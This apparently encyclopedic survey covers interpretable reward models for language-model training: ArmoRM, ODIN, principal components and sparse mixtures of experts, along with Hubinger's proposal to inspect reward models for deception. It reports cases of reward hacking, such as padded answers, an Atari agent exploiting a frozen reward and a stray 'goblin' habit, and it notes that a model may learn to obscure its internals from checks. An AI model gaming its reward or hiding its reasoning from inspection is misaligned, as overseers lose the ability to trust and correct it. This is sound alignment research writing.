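# Interpretable and decomposed reward models for language-model training

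## What a reward model is, and how it was meant to be inspected

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a language model's answer and returns one number, an estimate of how much a person would like the answer. Training a language model by trial and error requires far more judgements than a team of people can supply, so people judge only a sample of answers and the reward model learns to predict their judgements. It then scores the language model's answers in place of human judges. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it became widely known with the release of ChatGPT.

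Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025; latest version November 2026) describes RLHF as one component of post-training, which turns a raw text predictor into a usable assistant. Another component is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks a sum or runs tests on code. Reward models are still used for qualities that programs cannot check, such as style and the many preferences that people find hard to put into words.

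An ordinary reward model outputs a number without a reason, and researchers have tried to supply one in several ways. Some reward models return scores for named attributes (ArmoRM has nineteen), some write out criteria and a critique before the verdict (DeepSeek-GRM), and some compute the score from sparse features, which are internal signals that are mostly inactive at any given time (SARM).

### From comparisons to a score

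OpenAI's paper on its InstructGPT models, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), describes the standard method. About 40 contractors first wrote example answers to prompts, and OpenAI fine-tuned its GPT-3 model on them. The contractors then ranked sets of four to nine answers to the same prompt. Each ranking breaks into pairs (nine answers make 36), and each pair records only which answer a person ranked higher. For the reward model, OpenAI took the fine-tuned language model, removed the final layer that turns its internal state into words, and trained it to output a single number.

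Training uses the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns two scores into a probability. If answer A has the score r(A) and answer B the score r(B), then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

and the loss for one comparison is

loss = −log P(chosen answer preferred to rejected answer).

Suppose the network gives A a score of 1.5 and B a score of 0.5. The difference is 1, so the formula gives a 0.73 probability that a person prefers A. If the person chose A, the loss is 0.31, and training moves the two scores slightly further apart. If the person chose B, the loss is 1.31, and training pushes the scores closer together, about 2.7 times as strongly. A reward model is trained entirely by repeating these adjustments over tens of thousands of comparisons. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) still describes this loss as the default objective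 for reward modelling from paired preferences.

The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding ten to both changes nothing, and a score of 1.5 means nothing by itself. OpenAI therefore had to set the zero point itself, by shifting the scale so that the contractors' own answers averaged 0. The training data is also noisy, because the contractors who produced it agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

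The language model in training, called the policy, then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an optimisation algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. In full, the policy's training maximises

average of r(prompt, answer) − β × KL(policy, starting model).

The second term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the policy's distribution over answers has moved from that of the initial model, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalized. OpenAI added the term because a policy that moves far enough will produce answers that the reward model scores too highly.

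### What one number hides

InstructGPT's contractors also filled in a form of a dozen entries, marking whether an answer made things up, ignored the instruction, gave harmful advice and so on, but the loss above uses none of this. Nor does it record how they weighed one quality against another. OpenAI had them put helpfulness first when they labelled the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, and nobody could have recovered that choice from a score. RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* describes preferences as multidimensional but "squashed into one number". Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) conclude in their survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, that very different answers can therefore get the same score, such as a valid proof and a fabricated one.

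Length is the best-studied trait that reward models wrongly reward. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained policies on three sets of preferences. On WebGPT, a set of long-form questions and answers, the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). To measure how much of the gain in reward came from length, they sorted answers into bins 20 tokens wide and compared the policy before and after training within each bin. Only 2% of the gain on WebGPT remained within bins, and the rest came from a shift to longer answers. On technical questions, 53% remained. They then replaced the learned reward with a reward for closeness to a target length. The resulting policy beat the starting model in 56% of comparisons, against 58% for the policy trained on the learned reward. The judges were language models, which may themselves favour long answers,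 but the small difference still counts against the learned reward.

Developers have since tried to correct the bias toward long answers, and it has partly reversed. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models in *One Bias After Another*, using school mathematics problems that each had a wrong answer, a short right answer and a padded right answer. Length affected the scores of all five models. The oldest scored padded answers too highly, while several of the newer ones, whose developers had curated the data against verbosity, overcorrected and could score a short wrong answer above a long right one.

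What happened on WebGPT is called reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without raising the quality it stands for. It is an instance of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it. Some researchers use the term only when true quality falls, which would exclude longer answers that are no worse. An experiment with Atari games fits either definition. Researchers froze a finished reward model and trained a new agent against it. The agent's score according to the reward model kept rising, while its score in the game collapsed. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research agenda from DeepMind's safety team, reproduces the curves.

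In that experiment, the game score exposed the failure. Language models have no equivalent score, and an error can persist for months. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless case, in which ChatGPT developed a habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins. Staff first measured the habit in November 2025, when use of "goblin" had risen by 175% after a model launch. They eventually traced it to a reward signal meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality, which scored answers with creature words above comparable answers without them in 76.2% of the datasets they audited. By then the habit had spread to conversations outside that personality, and the next model, GPT-5.5, had already started training. The investigators found the cause by working backwards from the policy's outputs, which is a slow way to learn what a reward favours and depends on somebody noticing that the outputs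 are strange.

### The 2020 proposal

The 2018 agenda had already given reasons to inspect the reward directly. Learning the reward separately from the behaviour lets a developer decide whether to trust each one separately. A developer who understands the reward model knows what the agent is being trained to do, whatever it actually does. If judging a task is easier than performing it, the reward model should also be easier to interpret and debug than the policy. The agenda listed interpretability as one of several ways to build trust, but did not make it a required part of training.

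*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) sketches a proposal called "Narrow reward modeling + transparency tools" in Section 8. The sketch is a few pages long and includes no experiments.

1. Choose one particular problem or domain. Train a reward model on human feedback there and, jointly with it, an agent that pursues the reward. People keep judging what the agent does, so the reward model keeps improving on the situations the agent reaches.
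2. Train the agent to recognise situations unlike those it was trained on, and to halt when it meets one. (The KL penalty in RLHF is a distant relative. It makes straying expensive during training, but stops nothing afterwards.)
3. Have a person examine the reward model's internals with transparency tools, meaning any technique for reading what a network computes, and give feedback on what they find, as well as on the agent's behaviour.
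4. Do the same for the agent.

The narrowness is for safety, because an agent that stays inside its training distribution never has to rely on the reward model generalising well to situations nobody checked. Inspection is needed because a network can score well on the training task while having learned something else. Hubinger wanted a person to be able to catch deceptive or otherwise catastrophic behaviour developing in either network, and to feed that back into training.

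Deception is hard to see in a model's weights, so Hubinger suggests looking for a simpler property that excludes it. For the reward model, the inspector would verify that it predicts what people approve of without doing any optimisation of its own, meaning it does not search internally for outputs that serve some goal. If it does no optimisation, the inspector does not have to work out whether its goal is good. For the agent, the inspector would verify that it is myopic, meaning it chooses outputs by a fixed standard and not by their later consequences.

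Hubinger acknowledges the difficulties of this proposal. In several of the other ten, a person inspects a model with help from a version of that same model, so the inspector's abilities grow with the model's. Here, the human "gets no help from the model" and has to keep up with it using only tools.

It is also unclear whether the check for optimisation makes sense. Hubinger raises this doubt in the section on "microscope AI", a proposal to train a purely predictive model and learn from its internals, from which section 8 borrows the check. A good enough model of the world can answer questions such as what the best action would be for some agent in some state, which probably requires something like optimisation. There may then be no clear border between prediction and optimisation. Even if there is one, the tools must find it before the network becomes able to hide what it is doing. Discussing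 another proposal, Hubinger notes that a model may learn to obscure its internals if checks on them form part of its training signal. Step 3 seems open to the same objection, since it is meant to let the inspector's verdict shape the reward model.

Requiring myopia could limit the method to tasks with short-sighted rewards. Ordinary RLHF comes close to meeting this condition, because InstructGPT's training gives one reward for one answer and then ends the episode. Longer tasks don't meet it, since an agent takes many steps before anyone scores the result. Narrow systems may also be less useful than general ones, which Hubinger counts as a potentially major drawback.

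That last worry largely came true. Developers kept using reward models, but without the narrow scope or the inspection tools meant to go with them. InstructGPT's prompts already covered stories, summaries, chat and open questions, and Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) observed in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* that developers typically treat reward models as "disposable intermediaries". Interpretability research grew, but according to *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for examining reward models, researchers had built their tools almost entirely for models that generate text.

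### Four questions

Nobody has built the 2020 proposal, so it cannot be used directly as a standard for judging reward models. But it implies what an inspectable reward model would have to provide, and four questions follow from that.

Hubinger asked for feedback on internal behaviour, but an ordinary reward model gives an inspector only one number and billions of weights. Anything more that a person can read is progress, though a readable output, such as a score labelled "helpfulness", is a weaker form of interpretability than a readable mechanism.

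What people read about a reward model's score may not be what determines it. A network could output a high helpfulness rating while its reward depended on length, which would be worse than giving no rating because people would believe it. The 2018 agenda expressed the hope that natural language would make reward models easier to interpret, but added that the models would need to be trained for this purpose "without producing rationalizations". Researchers can test whether the reward depends on what people read by changing that text or rating and checking whether the reward changes too.

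It can be hard to correct a reward model in a way that survives training. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) took a strong public reward model, subtracted a penalty for length, and trained a small language model against the result. The average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But the policy's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on the open-ended trivia questions of TriviaQA fell from 0.56 to 0.41. Training without the penalty produced neither change. A likely reason is that the penalty made length a less effective way to score well, so the policy hedged less instead. Hedging adds words, and reward models already tend to give it lower scores. In tests by Fein and colleagues, reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the right answer came with an expression of doubt. The experiment covered one policy and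 one reward model, so the size of the effect may not carry over to others.

A developer could easily have missed it. Lamparth and colleagues prove that a real fix, a bias that has moved elsewhere and an overcorrection can give identical results on every measurement over a fixed set of test answers, even when the true quality of each answer is known. The three outcomes differ in the distribution of answers that the policy produces after training, which a fixed test set does not contain. Lamparth and colleagues also surveyed 30 published works on such fixes, and none reported enough to certify success. A case therefore passes on this question only if someone used the corrected reward to train a policy, or at least to select answers, and then measured traits other than the corrected one.

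Most interpretability results are positive findings, such as a feature for politeness or a criterion that the answer failed. Hubinger's checks were meant to establish that the reward model performs no optimisation and that neither network is developing deceptive behaviour. A list of things found, however long, does not establish that something is absent. The fuller evaluation that Lamparth and colleagues recommend has the same limit. It can establish only "no substitution within the measured panel", so the policy could still exploit any trait that nobody thought to include.

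## ArmoRM: a reward model with nineteen named scores

Training a reward model to output several named scores gives an inspector more than a single number. In *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) describe ArmoRM (Absolute-Rating Multi-Objective Reward Model), which they built from Llama-3 8B, an open language model from Meta with eight billion parameters. ArmoRM scores an answer on nineteen attributes, such as helpfulness, honesty and the readability of code, and combines the scores into one reward.

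The paper's main example of what this could achieve is correcting length bias. If a person could see that 40% of an answer's high score came from its helpfulness and 60% from its length, they would know the reward model favoured long answers and could change the weights so that only helpfulness counted.

### From ratings to scores

An ordinary reward model learns from comparisons, but many comparison datasets began as ratings. In UltraFeedback, for instance, GPT-4 rated each answer on several attributes, and developers later turned the ratings into pairs of better and worse answers. This conversion loses information, because a pair rated 1 and 5 gets the same label as a pair rated 2 and 3. Wang, Xiong and colleagues therefore trained ArmoRM on the original ratings.

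They started from a finished reward model, which another team had trained on Llama-3 8B with the Bradley–Terry loss, and kept everything except its output. This backbone turns a prompt and an answer into a list of 4,096 numbers, written here as f(prompt, answer). A new linear layer computes each attribute score as a weighted sum of those numbers:

score_i = w_i · f(prompt, answer)

Training chooses the weights w_i that bring the scores closest to the ratings:

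loss = sum over rated attributes i of (score_i − rating_i)²

The backbone stayed frozen, so training only had to fit about 78,000 weights, which an ordinary processor and a standard statistics package could handle. The backbone had already learned to predict which answer people would prefer overall, and adding a score called "honesty" changed nothing inside it. Training the new layer could only find the combination of existing signals that best predicted honesty ratings.

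The ratings came from eight datasets.

| Dataset | Rated examples | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 35,000 | helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity |
| UltraFeedback | 240,000 | overall score, instruction following, truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness |
| CodeUltraFeedback | 50,000 | complexity, style, explanation, instruction following and readability of code |
| BeaverTails | 30,000 | safety |
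| Prometheus | 200,000 | one overall score |
| Argilla-Capybara | 15,000 | overall quality |
| Argilla-OpenOrca | 13,000 | a judge model's score |
| Argilla-Math-Preference | 2,400 | shares UltraFeedback's instruction following |

Wang, Xiong and colleagues rescaled every rating to a 0–1 scale. Each answer has ratings only for its own dataset's attributes, and the loss excludes the rest. They kept similar attributes separate when different judges had rated them, so helpfulness appears twice. About 200 people in the United States rated HelpSteer, and GPT-4 rated UltraFeedback under different instructions.

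### The verbosity penalty and the gate

Training a policy requires a single reward, so ArmoRM combines the nineteen scores using weights that depend on the prompt. Safety, for example, should count heavily when a prompt invites a dangerous answer and much less when someone wants help with algebra. A small network called the gate takes the backbone's features for the prompt and outputs nineteen weights, which are never negative and add up to 1. The gate doesn't receive the answer, so two answers to the same prompt get the same weights, and a reader can compare the answers attribute by attribute.

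The rule against negative weights creates a problem. Most of the nineteen scores turned out to correlate strongly with verbosity, so any mixture of them would favour wordy answers, and the gate has no way to count verbosity against an answer. Wang, Xiong and colleagues dealt with this before the gate comes in, by subtracting a share of HelpSteer's verbosity score from each of the others:

adjusted_i = score_i − λ_i × verbosity

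They chose each λ_i so that, over UltraFeedback's answers, the adjusted score has a Spearman correlation of zero with the verbosity score. Spearman correlation compares rankings, so a zero means that wordier answers show no overall tendency to rank higher or lower on that attribute. The reward is then

R = g_1 × adjusted_1 + g_2 × adjusted_2 + … + g_19 × adjusted_19

where g_i is the gate's weight for attribute i.

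An invented example with two attributes shows how much the penalty can matter. The gate gives helpfulness a weight of 0.6 and correctness 0.4, and the penalty subtracts 0.2 times the verbosity score from each attribute's score.

| | Helpfulness | Correctness | Verbosity | Reward without penalty | Reward with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Answer B | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.60 |

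Without the penalty, A gets 0.6 × 0.70 + 0.4 × 0.80 = 0.74 and B gets 0.6 × 0.80 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.78, so B wins. The penalty takes 0.06 from A and 0.18 from B, so A wins by 0.68 to 0.60. Any penalty coefficient above about 0.07 is enough for A to win. A would also win without a penalty if the gate gave helpfulness less than a third of the weight.

A reader can follow all of this, which is an improvement on a single score of 0.78. But the scores don't show whether A deserved to win, because the penalty for B's extra words is the same whether they padded the answer or made it more helpful.

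The correction is guaranteed only for UltraFeedback's answers, and a policy in training will produce different ones. It also applies to each score separately. Even if every score has zero rank correlation with verbosity, their weighted sum may not, and ArmoRM's weights change from prompt to prompt.

Wang, Xiong and colleagues trained the gate on comparisons. They froze the backbone and the nineteen scores, and adjusted only the gate and a scaling factor β, which started at 100. They used the Bradley–Terry loss with βR as the score. They needed β because the rewards are so close together. Without it, a difference of 0.08, like the one between A and B after the penalty, would give only a 52% probability that people prefer the higher-scoring answer.

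### Benchmark results

RewardBench, the first benchmark for reward models, consists mainly of prompts with one better and one worse answer, and a model's score is roughly the percentage of pairs in which it ranks the better answer higher. ArmoRM scored 89.0, compared with 84.2 for GPT-4 Turbo acting as a judge and 89.3 for a 340-billion-parameter reward model from NVIDIA. The ordinary reward model that supplied ArmoRM's backbone scored 83.6, so using named scores at least did not reduce accuracy.

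ArmoRM's gate learned from ten additional preference datasets containing about a million pairs in total, including 80,000 from a collection of step-by-step mathematics. Wang, Xiong and colleagues did not continue training an ordinary reward model on the same pairs or try fixed weights in place of the gate, so we can't tell from their results how much of ArmoRM's performance is due to its structure and how much to the extra data.

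Nearly all of the gain came in two categories with doubtful labels. On "Chat Hard", where the worse answer is also fairly good, accuracy rose from 65.1 to 76.8. But GPT-4 decided which answer was better in part of that category. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) compared its best model with a rival whose training data included GPT-4's judgements. The rival led by at most 2.2 points where people had supplied the labels, and by 10.8 to 19.2 points where GPT-4 had. ArmoRM also learned from GPT-4's ratings. On "Reasoning", accuracy rose from 86.4 to 97.3. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) points out that the right answers to mathematics prompts in this category use one format for the final result and the wrong answers use another, so a reward model can do well by recognising the format.

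*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test that uses mostly new prompts. Most prompts have one right answer and three wrong ones, so guessing scores 25%. Models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original RewardBench, and ArmoRM drops by roughly that much, to 66.5. In the paper's table of leading models, whose entries date from 2025 or earlier, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B ranks first with 84.1. It is the same size as ArmoRM and returns a single number. Two versions of LMUnit, a language model used as a judge, follow with 82.1 and 80.5. The later QRM-Gemma-2-27B, which also breaks its reward into attributes, scores 76.7 with more than three times ArmoRM's parameters.

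These rankings are a poor guide to how a reward model performs in training. Malik and colleagues trained policies against 17 of their own reward models. Those that scored between 49.8 and 68.5 on the benchmark all produced about equally good results, provided that the reward model and the policy started from the same model and used similar prompts. ArmoRM scored 66.5, which is within that range.

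### What a name guarantees

ArmoRM's last step computes the reward as a weighted sum of the named scores, so people can see how each score affects it. If an answer's helpfulness score falls by 0.1 and the gate's weight for helpfulness is 0.6, the reward falls by exactly 0.06.

The step that computes the named scores is still opaque. Each score is a weighted sum of 4,096 unnamed numbers, and Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) object in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* that nobody can trace such a score to anything more specific in the answer. Tools for examining the model's internals have not solved this so far. *reward-lens* found almost no relation between how much a component of ArmoRM appears to contribute to the reward and the effect of replacing it.

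A score's name therefore guarantees only that the score was fitted to ratings with that name. We don't know how well each score fits, because Wang, Xiong and colleagues reported accuracy for the final reward but not for the nineteen scores. At least ten of the scores predict another model's ratings, since GPT-4 supplied the ratings for UltraFeedback's five attributes and a language-model judge supplied those for CodeUltraFeedback's five. ArmoRM's "honesty" score, for example, estimates the honesty rating GPT-4 would give an answer. HelpSteer, which used human raters, contributed about 6% of the rated examples.

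*HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) argued that ordinary preference data does not specify what makes one answer more helpful than another, so a model may learn that longer is better. NVIDIA therefore created a dataset in which one person rated each answer on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. For the successor, *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) hired about 1,000 raters and had at least three of them rate every answer from 0 to 4 on the same five attributes. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), began at 0.47 for helpfulness and 0.17 for coherence. After clearer guidelines, repeated reviews and the removal of about half of all annotations, it reached 0.79 for helpfulness and correctness and 0.55 for verbosity, but only a moderate 0.43 for coherence and complexity.

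The ratings also overlap. In HelpSteer2, the correlation between helpfulness and correctness is 0.943, so a linear fit on one explains 89% of the variance in the other. Helpfulness correlates less strongly with coherence (0.50), complexity (0.18) and verbosity (0.06). *AMoPO* (2025), a paper on training policies on several attributes at once, also found that scores for helpfulness, correctness and instruction following rise together roughly linearly.

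This overlap makes the gate's weights less informative. When two scores are nearly the same, moving weight from one to the other hardly changes which answer wins, so a weight of 0.6 on helpfulness and 0.4 on correctness is poor evidence that the reward depends more on helpfulness. *AMoPO* suggests, based on this overlap, that developers who struggle to make answers more correct might start by making them more helpful. That inference seems hasty, since the ratings may move together simply because raters mark wrong answers as unhelpful. A policy that found some other way to look helpful would then gain nothing in correctness.

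Verbosity and helpfulness have a correlation of only 0.26 in the original HelpSteer ratings, which ArmoRM used. Yet most of ArmoRM's scores correlated so strongly with verbosity that they needed a penalty. That bias probably came more from GPT-4's ratings or the backbone than from the human raters.

NVIDIA's own later work moved away from attributes. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues trained one reward model on all five HelpSteer2 attributes and another on helpfulness alone. The helpfulness model scored slightly higher on RewardBench, 93.0 against 92.4, and nobody had to decide how to weigh five scores that might conflict. They also asked the raters to compare answers. In 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness ratings, the raters still consistently preferred one answer, so the ratings did not capture everything people cared about. They trained their best model on helpfulness ratings first and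 then on comparisons, and it reached 94.1 with a single output.

They acknowledged that a plain reward is harder to interpret than attribute scores. A predicted rating of 4 means "perfectly helpful" on any prompt, whereas their best model's rewards ran from −33.5 to 2.7 and had no fixed meaning. They still recommended attribute scores for filtering data or helping a human reviewer. But HelpSteer3-Preference has no attribute ratings of its own. Its raters, from 77 countries and regions, made more than 40,000 comparisons, choosing the better answer and explaining why in a sentence or two.

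Another reason to do without named attributes is the cost of collecting separate ratings for each one. Other researchers have let reward models learn their components without any labels.

### ODIN's separate score for length

A score's name is on firmer ground when it refers to something a program can measure. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, gave a reward model two outputs, one for length and one for quality, and then discarded the first. The two share a backbone, and during training their sum has to predict people's preferences under the usual Bradley–Terry loss. Two more terms pull them apart:

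length loss = |corr(quality score, length)| − corr(length score, length)

orthogonality loss = |W_Q · W_L|

The length loss is lowest when the quality score is uncorrelated with the number of tokens and the length score is perfectly correlated with it. The weights W_Q and W_L turn the backbone's features into the quality and length scores, respectively, and the orthogonality loss pushes them to use separate directions in those features. These losses are meant to make the length score capture preferences that length alone can explain. Policy training uses only the quality score.

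Chen and colleagues trained this on about 22,000 human comparisons. The quality score's correlation with length was −0.03, and its accuracy was 69.2%, against 70.1% for an ordinary reward model. Some loss of accuracy was to be expected, because people had chosen the longer answer in 66% of the test pairs and the quality score could no longer rely on length as much to predict their choices.

The near-zero correlation overstates the success, though. When people had preferred the shorter answer, the ordinary reward model scored it higher 39.3% of the time and the quality score did so 45.4% of the time, still below chance. Combined with the accuracy on the other pairs, these figures imply that the quality score favored the longer answer in about 73% of pairs, compared with 78% for the ordinary model and 66% for people. A likely reason is that the training loss measures correlation across answers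 to many different prompts, while a preference is a choice between two answers to one prompt. ArmoRM's penalty has the same weakness, because its λ values also come from correlations over a whole dataset.

Chen and colleagues also trained policies, which the ArmoRM paper did not do. They used two reinforcement-learning algorithms, PPO and ReMax, and ran each with many settings. GPT-4 judged the answers, and because it tends to favour long ones, they compared policies with similar average lengths. At 210 tokens and above, the best policies trained on ODIN's quality score beat the best ones trained on an ordinary reward, even though the ordinary runs also used length penalties and caps on the reward. Eight students compared answers to 60 prompts for each pair of policies, again at matched lengths, and preferred ODIN's by a margin that grew as answers got longer.

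Chen and colleagues also measured traits other than length. Scores on tests of knowledge, reading and difficult reasoning stayed about the same after training, and accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, rose from 32.7% to about 34.6%. These measurements meet much of the standard that Lamparth and colleagues set for a correction, but Chen and colleagues did not check how confident the policies' responses sounded, the trait to which the bias shifted in Lamparth's experiment.

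Answer length is still a problem. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), ordinary reinforcement learning doubled the average answer length of Qwen3-8B, an open model, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens on a chat benchmark. The paper's method rescales rewards by length during the policy's training, without changing the reward model. With this method, answers averaged 1,178 tokens, while the benchmark score rose from 77.2 to 92.8.

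### Policies trained on named scores

Wang, Xiong and colleagues tested ArmoRM only on RewardBench, so evidence about its effect on policies has to come from other work. *SimPO* (2024) trains a policy directly on pairs of better and worse answers. It first used a ranking model called PairRM to choose the pairs and later switched to ArmoRM. After the switch, the policy's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, which corrects for length, rose from 44.7% to 53.7%, and its answers became about 3% shorter. On Arena-Hard, the win rate rose from 33.8% to 36.5%, and answers became about 5% longer. ArmoRM was clearly the better ranker, and the policy did not learn to pad its answers. But SimPO used only ArmoRM's final reward, so a good reward model with one output might have done as well.

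*Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) does use the separate scores. It trains a small Llama model on preferences built from two equally weighted ArmoRM attributes at a time, then measures five attributes, three of which were not used in training. Named scores are meant to allow this kind of steering. However, the measurements also come from ArmoRM, so a policy that had learned to exploit one of its scores would look as though it had improved. ArmoRM also lacks separate scores for some traits, including social bias, which *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) tests for in ArmoRM and four other reward models.

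The most informative training runs used HelpSteer2's human ratings. Wang, Dong and colleagues trained a reward model with 70 billion parameters to predict the five attributes, and combined three of them with fixed weights:

reward = 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence

The reward gave no weight to complexity or verbosity. After a policy was trained on it with PPO, the policy's average answer went from 1,514 to 1,497 characters. Its score for general helpfulness on MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn conversations, rose from 7.96 to 8.13. Its score on TruthfulQA fell from 0.60 to 0.56, even though correctness had the largest weight in the reward.

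The same team also used the formula to pick the best and worst of ten answers, then trained a policy on those pairs. That policy scored 0.63 on TruthfulQA, so the ratings probably didn't cause the PPO run's poor result. The team suspects that the PPO run went wrong because its prompts contained few multiple-choice questions, the format TruthfulQA uses, so the policy could get worse at them without losing reward.

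## Sparse mixture-of-experts: components learned without labels

Several groups have tried to split a reward into parts using only ordinary A-or-B preferences, and then to work out what each part means.

### Principal components

The simplest method trains no new reward at all. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, ran 550,000 comparisons through a frozen backbone and recorded how its features differed between the two answers:

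z = f(prompt, chosen answer) − f(prompt, rejected answer)

Principal component analysis then finds the direction in which these differences vary most, the direction at right angles to it that varies most in what remains, and so on. Mathematically, the directions are the eigenvectors of the average of z zᵀ. Each direction w works as a reward, w · f(prompt, answer), so a backbone with 2,048 features yields 2,048 rewards. To fit a particular user, Luo and colleagues weight the components by how well each one predicts a handful of that user's choices:

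weight_i = exp(−loss_i) / sum over j of exp(−loss_j)

where loss_i is component i's Bradley–Terry loss on those choices.

Some components match recognisable qualities. Luo and colleagues tested the top 100 components on Reasonable Preference Reversal (RPR), a dataset in which each pair of answers comes with two criteria and the better answer depends on which one applies. When the criterion was humour, one component picked the right answer 96% of the time, compared with 69% for a single reward trained on the same comparisons. But that component was the best of 100 on a fairly small test, so its score is probably partly luck.

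With five examples per criterion to set the weights, the components reached 90.0% on RPR, up from 71.4% for the single reward. A hundred random directions, weighted the same way, reached 84.8%, so most of the gain came from having many directions to choose from, regardless of what they represented. But on a larger backbone, random directions accounted for about a third of the gain.

The formula helps explain why, because swapping the chosen and rejected answers turns z into −z, which leaves z zᵀ unchanged. So apart from a step that centres the data, the components don't depend on which answer people preferred. They are the main ways answers differ, and preferences enter only through the backbone and the weights. Luo and colleagues note that a component's sign is arbitrary, and they did not examine the thousands of components by hand.

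### Experts and a router

Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, used the preferences themselves to shape the components. They assume that each comparison comes from one of K hidden groups of people, each with its own reward r_k. A router takes the prompt and outputs a weight π_k for each group, and

P(A preferred to B) = sum over k of π_k(prompt) × σ(r_k(A) − r_k(B))

where σ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry formula. Training minimises −log of this probability for the answer that people chose. Shen and colleagues prove that when groups disagree, a single Bradley–Terry reward has an error that no amount of training can remove.

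The mixture will not necessarily find the real groups. Suppose half of all people want one thing from an answer and the other half want exactly the opposite. Every comparison then splits 50–50, just as it would if everyone were indifferent. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) uses this example to prove that one A-or-B choice per person cannot identify hidden types of preference, however many people take part. One choice among three answers per person can identify them if rewards are linear and some mild conditions hold.

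The same even split could also come from people who had no preference but had to choose. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) shows that asking the same person twice reveals how much of the disagreement is lasting, and that letting people abstain reveals how many had no preference. Anonymous A-or-B labels can't be used to measure either.

MiCRo's router initially receives only the prompt, so in practice the hidden groups are groups of prompts. Its experts can specialise in kinds of prompt, such as recipes or legal questions, but the router cannot distinguish between two people who disagree about the same recipe.

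Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, kept this architecture and examined what its experts had learned. They froze a reward model with three billion parameters and trained K linear experts and a small router on its features. As in ArmoRM, the reward is a weighted sum of scores (here the router's weight π_k times the expert's score r_k, summed over the experts), but no expert is assigned a named attribute in advance. Ordinary training did not give the experts distinct roles. The router gave every expert nearly the same weight on every prompt, and the experts' outputs were strongly correlated. MiCRo adds a training term that favours even routing, which makes this outcome more likely.

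Wang and colleagues instead added three terms to the loss. To make the router commit to a few experts on each prompt, they penalise the entropy of its weights:

sparsity loss = average over prompts of H(π) / log K, where H(π) = −sum over k of π_k log π_k

This is 0 when one expert gets all the weight and 1 when all get the same. The router could satisfy it by sending every prompt to a single expert, so another term rewards even use of the experts across a batch of prompts:

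balance loss = −H(average of π over the batch) / log K

When Wang and colleagues applied the sparsity term without this one, the router did collapse onto one expert. The last term penalises experts for judging answers alike. If Δ_k is expert k's score for the chosen answer minus its score for the rejected one, then

diversity loss = average over pairs of experts i and j of corr(Δ_i, Δ_j)²

The full loss is the preference loss plus 0.5 × sparsity, 0.5 × balance and 2 × diversity. Wang and colleagues call the result a sparse mixture of experts.

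### Four hidden topics

To check the experts against known categories, Wang and colleagues used Stanford Human Preferences, a dataset in which Reddit votes determine which of two replies is better. They sorted its subforums into four categories (academic, professional, cooking and fiction), hid the categories from the model, and trained five experts on 36,000 comparisons. They labelled each expert with the most common category among the 50 validation prompts on which it received the most weight.

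An expert's purity is the share of its 50 highest-weighted test prompts that belong to its labelled category. Its specialisation, in percentage points, is its accuracy on that category minus the average accuracy of all five experts on the same category.

| | Ordinary mixture | MiCRo | Sparse mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 72.9% | 72.6% | 70.2% |
| Routing entropy (1 is even) | 0.996 | 1.000 | 0.157 |
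| Correlation between experts | 0.594 | 0.525 | 0.010 |
| Categories covered | 67% | 42% | 100% |
| Purity | 60.8% | 50.3% | 84.8% |
| Specialisation | −0.43 | 0.24 | 5.56 |

The added terms clearly changed the routing. The ordinary mixture's 60.8% is also weaker than it looks, because 41% of the test prompts were academic, so an expert labeled "academic" would score about that much by chance.

The evidence that the experts themselves match their labels is weaker. In a run that Wang and colleagues break down by category, the expert labelled "fiction" was the most accurate of the five on fiction, but also on academic and professional questions. The specialisation score compares an expert with the average of all five, so an expert can score well without being the best at its own topic. The router often sent academic and professional prompts to less accurate experts, which Wang and colleagues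 think explains most of the lost accuracy. A single reward trained on the same data reached 70.7%, so splitting the reward into five sparse experts did not make it more accurate.

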